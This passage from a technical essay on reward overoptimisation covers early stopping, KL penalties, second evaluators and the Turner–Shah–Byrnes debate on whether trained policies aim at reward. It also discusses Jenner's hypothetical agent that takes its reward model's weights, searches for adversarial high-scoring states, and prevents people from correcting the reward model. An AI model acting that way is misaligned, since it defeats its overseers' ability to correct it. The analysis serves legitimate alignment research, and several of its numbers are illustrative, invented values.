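where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the setup. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the curve runs as follows.

| KL divergence (nats) | True gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.44 |
| 28 | 1.59 (peak) |
| 100 | 1.09 |
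| 207 | 0 |
| 400 | −1.97 |

If the formula holds, the stopping point doesn't have to be precise. Ending the run at half the best divergence loses about 5% of the peak gain, and ending it at twice the best divergence loses about 8%. But the peak is hard to predict from early measurements. Changing b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 28 nats to 81, yet raises the gain at 4 nats only from 1.18 to 1.25.

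The general rise and fall in true reward is better supported than this equation. Karwowski and colleagues summarise Gao's main finding as a rise and fall that became less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. Their own experiments don't test the formula. They show that a similar rise and fall is common in quite different tasks, though in most of those tasks the true reward never fell.

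Gao's formula can't be a general law, because the robot example follows a different one. If the robot's actions have fixed noise of 0.5, the true gain is 0.78d − 0.5d². It peaks at 0.6 nats and falls to zero at 2.5, about four times the divergence at the peak, whereas in Gao's formula that ratio is always about 7.4. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with independent and light-tailed errors, true utility can keep growing as the penalty weakens, with no peak.

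Engineers would therefore have to fit a and b again for each new system. To do that, they would need to measure true worth during training, and if those measurements extend past the peak, the engineers can find the peak without a formula.

### Why the number of steps is a poor guide

A safe number of steps for one training method may be far too many for another. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a sampling method. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on the aesthetic scale. At 200 times that speed, DRaFT would need 250 images, or about 60 updates of four images each. Engineers who used DDPO's step count for DRaFT would train it long past that score.

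Even closely related methods learn at different speeds. One version of DRaFT adds fresh noise to each finished image, repeats the last denoising step, and combines the resulting gradients. It learns about twice as fast as the version that differentiates the last step only once. A lower learning rate also delayed the robot's peak.

KL divergence and the evaluator's score are better measures of progress, since the first tracks how far the policy has moved and the second tracks how much it has gained. But neither shows whether the latest gain is real.

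### Stopping compared with other remedies

Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting exploitation in DRaFT. They trained the generator on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the gains were real. The large training runs had 10,000 updates of 16 images each.

For early stopping, they evaluated checkpoints, which are copies of the generator saved during the run. For the KL penalty, they penalised the squared difference between the trained and original generators' noise predictions in the last denoising step. Each penalty strength needed its own run. The last remedy was to shrink the low-rank change BA after training, so that each weight matrix W becomes

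W + cBA

with c between 0 and 1. Scaling worked best on PickScore. It also needs only one training run, since engineers can try many values of c afterwards. For a generator trained on three rewards at once, Clark and colleagues used c = 0.75 to reduce overfitting to the rewards.

In the original robot example, all three remedies lead to the same policies. Stopping after three steps, halving the final weights, or adding a penalty of a₁² + a₂² all give an action of about (0.5, 0.75). The remedies differ when the policy learns some behaviours faster than others.

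Suppose the twist responds twice as strongly to its weight as the push does. The policy then learns the twist four times as fast, because the stronger response increases both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the action. After one step the action is (0.2, 1.2), with a true value of −2.08, and no later checkpoint is better than the untrained policy. Multiplying the final weights by 0.31 gives a true value of −0.69, so in this case scaling the weights works better than stopping early.

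If the push responds twice as strongly instead, the first checkpoint is at (0.8, 0.3) and has a true value of −0.13. Scaling the final weights still gives −0.69 at best, so stopping early does better.

Scaling therefore works better than stopping early when the exploit develops before the useful behaviour, and worse when it develops afterwards. This might explain the result for DRaFT if the generator learned the style HPSv2 scores highly early in training, but the comparison doesn't test this. Scaling also leaves the training objective unchanged, and choosing c raises the same problem as choosing when to stop.

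### Checking with a second evaluator

Engineers often use a second evaluator the way that comparison uses PickScore. They train on one evaluator, score the checkpoints with another, and keep the highest-scoring checkpoint. This catches only errors that the two evaluators don't share.

Suppose the robot's critic has the false slope 3a₂, and engineers use a second critic with a smaller false slope to decide when to stop training. The table shows the true value where the second critic's score peaks, for very small training steps.

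| False slope in the second critic | Action when training stops | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.31, 0.46) | −0.69 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.81) | −0.87 |
| 2 | (0.77, 1.15) | −1.38 |
| 3 | (1, 1.5) | −2.25 |

If the second critic shares more than about 44% of the error, stopping training when that critic's score peaks makes the robot perform worse than it would with no training.

HPSv2 and PickScore may well share errors, because both started from the same pretrained network and learned from people's choices between generated images. If that network or those people overrate some style, both scores will rise as the generator adopts it. Using a different starting network wouldn't fully solve this, since the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues produced also scored highly on a reward model built on a different language model.

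A second evaluator is still much better than none. In *GARDO*'s run without a penalty, HPSv3 scores fell while the training reward rose, which revealed damage that the reward did not show. Choosing a checkpoint also puts little pressure on the second evaluator, because no gradient passes through it and there may be only ten or twenty candidates. The pressure grows if engineers use the same evaluator to choose learning rates, penalties and reward models over hundreds of runs. If they add it to the training objective, the policy starts to exploit the evaluator's errors too, and they need a new evaluator to check for damage.

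### How recent systems choose a checkpoint

Voelcker and colleagues and Dong and colleagues recently trained policies for a fixed number of steps on simulated tasks, where the simulator measures real success. For open-ended text, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run according to its win rate, as judged by the same language model that had supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. Stopping this way could not correct the judge's mistakes.

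*EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applies pathwise training to a generator that turns written descriptions into human movement. The reward measures how well the movement matches the description, using a network originally built to retrieve motions from text. The generator is updated after each denoising step, which reduces memory use. Training saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the code supports early stopping on a validation set. The main version has no KL penalty.

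The results show why the choice of validation measure matters. One standard measure is how often a network ranks the correct description first for a given movement.

| Movements | Correct description ranked first | Distance from real movements (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 51.1% | 0.002 |
| Generator before training | 48.1% | 0.473 |
| EasyTune | 58.1% | 0.132 |
| EasyTune with a KL penalty | 57.5% | 0.172 |

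The trained generator's movements score higher than recordings of real people on the test of how well a movement matches its description. The generated movements may illustrate the text more clearly, but the test resembles the training reward, so some of the gain could come from errors the two share. Once the matching score exceeds that of real recordings, a further increase is a weak reason to prefer a later checkpoint. The distance from real movements, which also improved greatly, is a more useful check because it doesn't depend on whether a movement matches its text.

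Tan and colleagues also ran a user study to look for reward hacking. They generated movements for 100 descriptions before and after training, and five people evaluated each movement. The trained generators did better, and they reported no signs of reward hacking. This is good evidence that training helped overall, but it can't show that training stopped at the right time, because a policy well past its peak can still beat the untrained one. On the invented curve above, a policy at 100 nats has lost almost a third of its peak gain but would still win this comparison.

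## Does the trained policy itself look for the evaluator's errors?

An attacker runs a new search for every input, but a trained policy need not search. Training used the evaluator's gradient to adjust the policy's weights. When the policy acts, it computes an output from those weights, normally without access to the evaluator. DRaFT's generator, for example, turns a prompt and noise into an image without using the reward model, so it can repeat exploits learned during training but can't look for new ones.

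A more capable policy might search for the evaluator's errors itself, by predicting what the evaluator would score highly and choosing its actions to match. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that an evaluator is easier to exploit once the system it evaluates has situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people score it). The risk also grows with the computing power the system can use to develop an exploit.

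If the policy's weights contain a model of the evaluator and a way of searching it, the policy can work out a separate exploit for each state, as an attacker would. This could remove one difference between training and an attack, which is that only the attacker treats each input separately.

### What reward does to a policy

Researchers disagree about whether training produces such a policy. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it usually won't. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

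In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at those moments are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button produces reward. Turner sees no reason why the robot would then seize the button, because thoughts about getting reward played no part in its earlier successes. In his account, reward shapes the agent's habits of thought and doesn't have to become its goal.

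Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about that. Some theorems guarantee that a learning method finds the policy with the most reward, but they require the agent to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

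In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano makes a stronger case that training selects for policies that seek reward. Once a system understands the world well, it tends to get more reward by choosing actions for the reward they will bring than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that this pressure may be constant when people supply the reward, since an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action they will rate highest. Steven Byrnes agrees, other things being equal, but notes that factors such as regularisation could favour a policy with slightly lower reward. He would weaken Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "it won't necessarily".

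Byrnes's version is easier to defend. Turner's argument shows that a high-scoring policy need not aim at the score, but it doesn't show how often training will produce one that does aim at it. Turner says that training on many different tasks could strengthen reward-focused thinking, because such thinking helps with every task while each specialised skill helps with only one. He also says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now common. Such a model may represent graders and their preferences before it receives any reward.

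### Do pathwise gradients change the argument?

*Reward is not the optimization target* originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew that as a general claim about policy gradients. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, including PPO and REINFORCE, which learn from sampled actions.

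A pathwise update fits the original description even less well. It changes the output in whichever direction the critic scores higher, rather than strengthening what the policy has just done. Suppose the robot with two controls has never twisted its wrist. A sampler that varies only the push learns nothing about twisting, but the first pathwise update adds a twist of 0.3. In the button example, a critic might learn that scores rise as the robot's arm gets closer to the button, perhaps because the arm was often nearby when someone pressed it. The pathwise gradient would then move the arm towards the button even if the arm had never touched it.

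Lack of exploration protects a policy less under pathwise training, because the critic's guesses about untried actions replace trials. It still gives some protection, since a pathwise policy can get stuck on a lower peak, as DDPG did. Real returns can also correct the critic once the policy tries an overrated action.

Turner's claim about the agent's goals may hold up better. A pathwise gradient changes the policy's weights without giving the policy a copy of the critic or a reason to model one. The robot that learns to twist its wrist might simply twist it in every state. Turner thinks his main lessons apply beyond the methods he first analysed, but he allows that the choice of algorithm could affect which goals an agent acquires, and that some algorithm might produce true reward optimisers. Extending his conclusion to pathwise training is therefore plausible, but it needs a separate argument.

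### Agents that aim at a grade

Turner makes a separate argument about agents that do aim at an evaluator's score. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader, his word for the evaluator, rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that aims only for a high rating has a reason to find any plan that the grader overrates, even one that produces no diamonds. If it succeeds perfectly at its aim, it is searching for adversarial inputs to the grader.

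He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard. In one version the boy cares only about what she would judge hard work, and in the other he cares about working hard. Both behave well at first, but as they become cleverer, the first boy studies the flaws in her judgement and looks for strange acts that she would rate at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second boy may make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for them, because being fooled would mean he did less of it.

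The danger grows with the number of plans considered, because picking the highest score favours overestimates. It is greatest when the search covers every possible plan. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He expects little trouble when the actor can choose from only a few actions.

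Turner accepts using an evaluator in training, for example to teach an agent to care about diamonds, and objects only to making the evaluator's grade the agent's goal. His argument is therefore about what the trained agent searches for, while the comparison with adversarial attacks is about the search carried out by the training process.

Rohin Shah replies that teaching the right values runs into the same difficulty. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward them, the agent may learn to value pictures. If they reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", it may one day fill the universe with quartz. A fair comparison has to weigh the risk that an agent tricks its grader against the risk that it acquires slightly wrong values, and Shah thinks Turner examines only the first.

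Shah also thinks a grader could be good enough without being perfect. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan and the agent's whole training history as well as the plan itself, and it could reject plans that make the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. If the grader were unsure whether people wanted diamonds or sapphires, it could favour plans that help people decide, whereas an agent with fixed values needs the right answer during training.

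Turner answers that values tolerate errors better than graders do. Two students can care about school in slightly different ways and both do well, but if a grader greatly overrates even one plan, that is enough to ruin a search over all plans. Shah responds with the example of an agent that values diamonds and discovers a cheaper way to make them that leaves impurities. The agent has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency pushes it towards any mistake in its own concept of a diamond. Turner says that this agent would try to avoid such mistakes, while an agent that aims for high grades from a grader would seek out the grader's mistakes.

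The disagreement partly depends on whose standard defines a mistake. Byrnes points out that if the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, a clever invention by the agent's standard can be an exploit by the programmer's. This conflict is easy to overlook when the description leaves out the programmer. For example, if training through the faulty critic taught the robot to value twisting its wrist for its own sake, the robot would have no interest in fooling the critic, but it would still twist its wrist because of the critic's error.

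Byrnes also separates two meanings of optimising an evaluation. The first is choosing plans by an internal assessment of which is better, which any agent that compares plans does. The second is having a high assessment as the goal, which is true of only some agents, such as a person who wants to feel successful but doesn't care about succeeding. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this distinction. He had already clarified, after an earlier exchange with Byrnes, that he objects to agents whose main or only goal is the grader's output.

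The boundary is still hard to draw in a working system. Turner sketched in code an agent that values diamonds. It repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps those that raise its own estimate of diamond production. Shah said this looked like exactly the kind of grader optimisation Turner opposes. Turner replied that his agent and a grader optimiser would have learned to propose different plans, because training had rewarded them for different things, but he admitted he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction. His argument gives a good reason not to make a score an agent's goal, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether training has done so by accident.

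### A planner that attacks its reward model

Erik Jenner describes what could happen if an agent did aim for a high score from its reward model. He generously assumes that the agent can plan actions it has never tried and that people can supply a perfect reward signal. That signal is too expensive to use at every step, so they train the reward model on it alongside the agent.

Such an agent could obtain the reward model's weights, use gradient ascent to find states with extremely high scores, and then work out how to bring those states about. The policy itself would then be running the standard adversarial attack. Jenner doesn't expect this exact plan, but uses it to show how strongly an agent might optimise against the reward model. He compares the likely result with the images, usually not of dogs, that researchers get by maximising a classifier's confidence that an image shows a dog.

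Retraining the reward model may come too late, because a planner can use its world model to find an exploit without trying it, and the first attempt might be catastrophic. The planner might also foresee that people would correct the reward model and stop them, since the current reward model would give the results of that correction a low score.

Jenner considers penalising unfamiliar outcomes, training the agent on a range of possible reward functions, and keeping it close to familiar sequences of actions. He doubts any of these is sure to work, for much the same reasons that limit KL penalties and paired critics. His best guess is that the problem is serious, but he wouldn't be shocked if more capable reward models turned out to be robust enough.

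His argument assumes that the agent aims for the reward model's score, which Turner disputes. It also requires an agent that can plan. An image generator that produces one picture from a prompt cannot obtain a reward model's weights, while a general agent with access to a computer might.

### Two policies with the same exploit

Suppose two robots have finished training on the critic with the false slope 3a₂. Both choose (1, 1.5), the action that this critic scores highest. The first has stored the action as a habit, while the second has an accurate model of the critic and uses it to calculate the best-scoring action each time. Engineers then replace the critic without changing either robot's weights, and the second robot finds out how the new critic scores actions.

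| Critic in use | Habit: action and true value | Modelling: action and true value |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with error 3a₂ | (1, 1.5), −2.25 | (1, 1.5), −2.25 |
| Corrected, with no error | (1, 1.5), −2.25 | (1, 0), 0 |
| New, with error 4a₁ | (1, 1.5), −2.25 | (3, 0), −4 |

Correcting the critic immediately fixes the second robot's behaviour, but the first robot keeps twisting its wrist. If the corrected critic has a new error, the second robot exploits it at once, while the first robot's behaviour stays the same.

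Further training reduces the difference. With a step size of 0.1, ten pathwise updates through the corrected critic reduce the first robot's twist from 1.5 to 0.16. Ten updates through the critic with the new error bring the robot's true value to about −3.2, and more updates would bring it closer to −4. A policy that works by habit can therefore still reach a new exploit, but only through updates that engineers can monitor and stop.

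The two robots behave identically under the original critic. If they add the same noise to their actions, the KL divergence between them is zero, so a KL penalty is the same for both, and so is the result of any stopping rule based on their scores or outputs. To tell them apart by behaviour, an experimenter would have to change the evaluator, make sure the policy knows about the change, and keep the policy's weights fixed. Even then, a policy that models the old evaluator and hasn't understood the change would look like one that acts by habit.

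Turner, Shah, Byrnes and Jenner argue mainly from thought experiments, and no one seems to have run this test on a policy trained by pathwise gradients. The results for DRaFT and simulated robots show which outputs training produced, but the researchers didn't replace the evaluator and check whether the policy responded before further training. The results are good evidence that training can find an evaluator's errors, but they don't show whether a trained policy ever looks for them itself.
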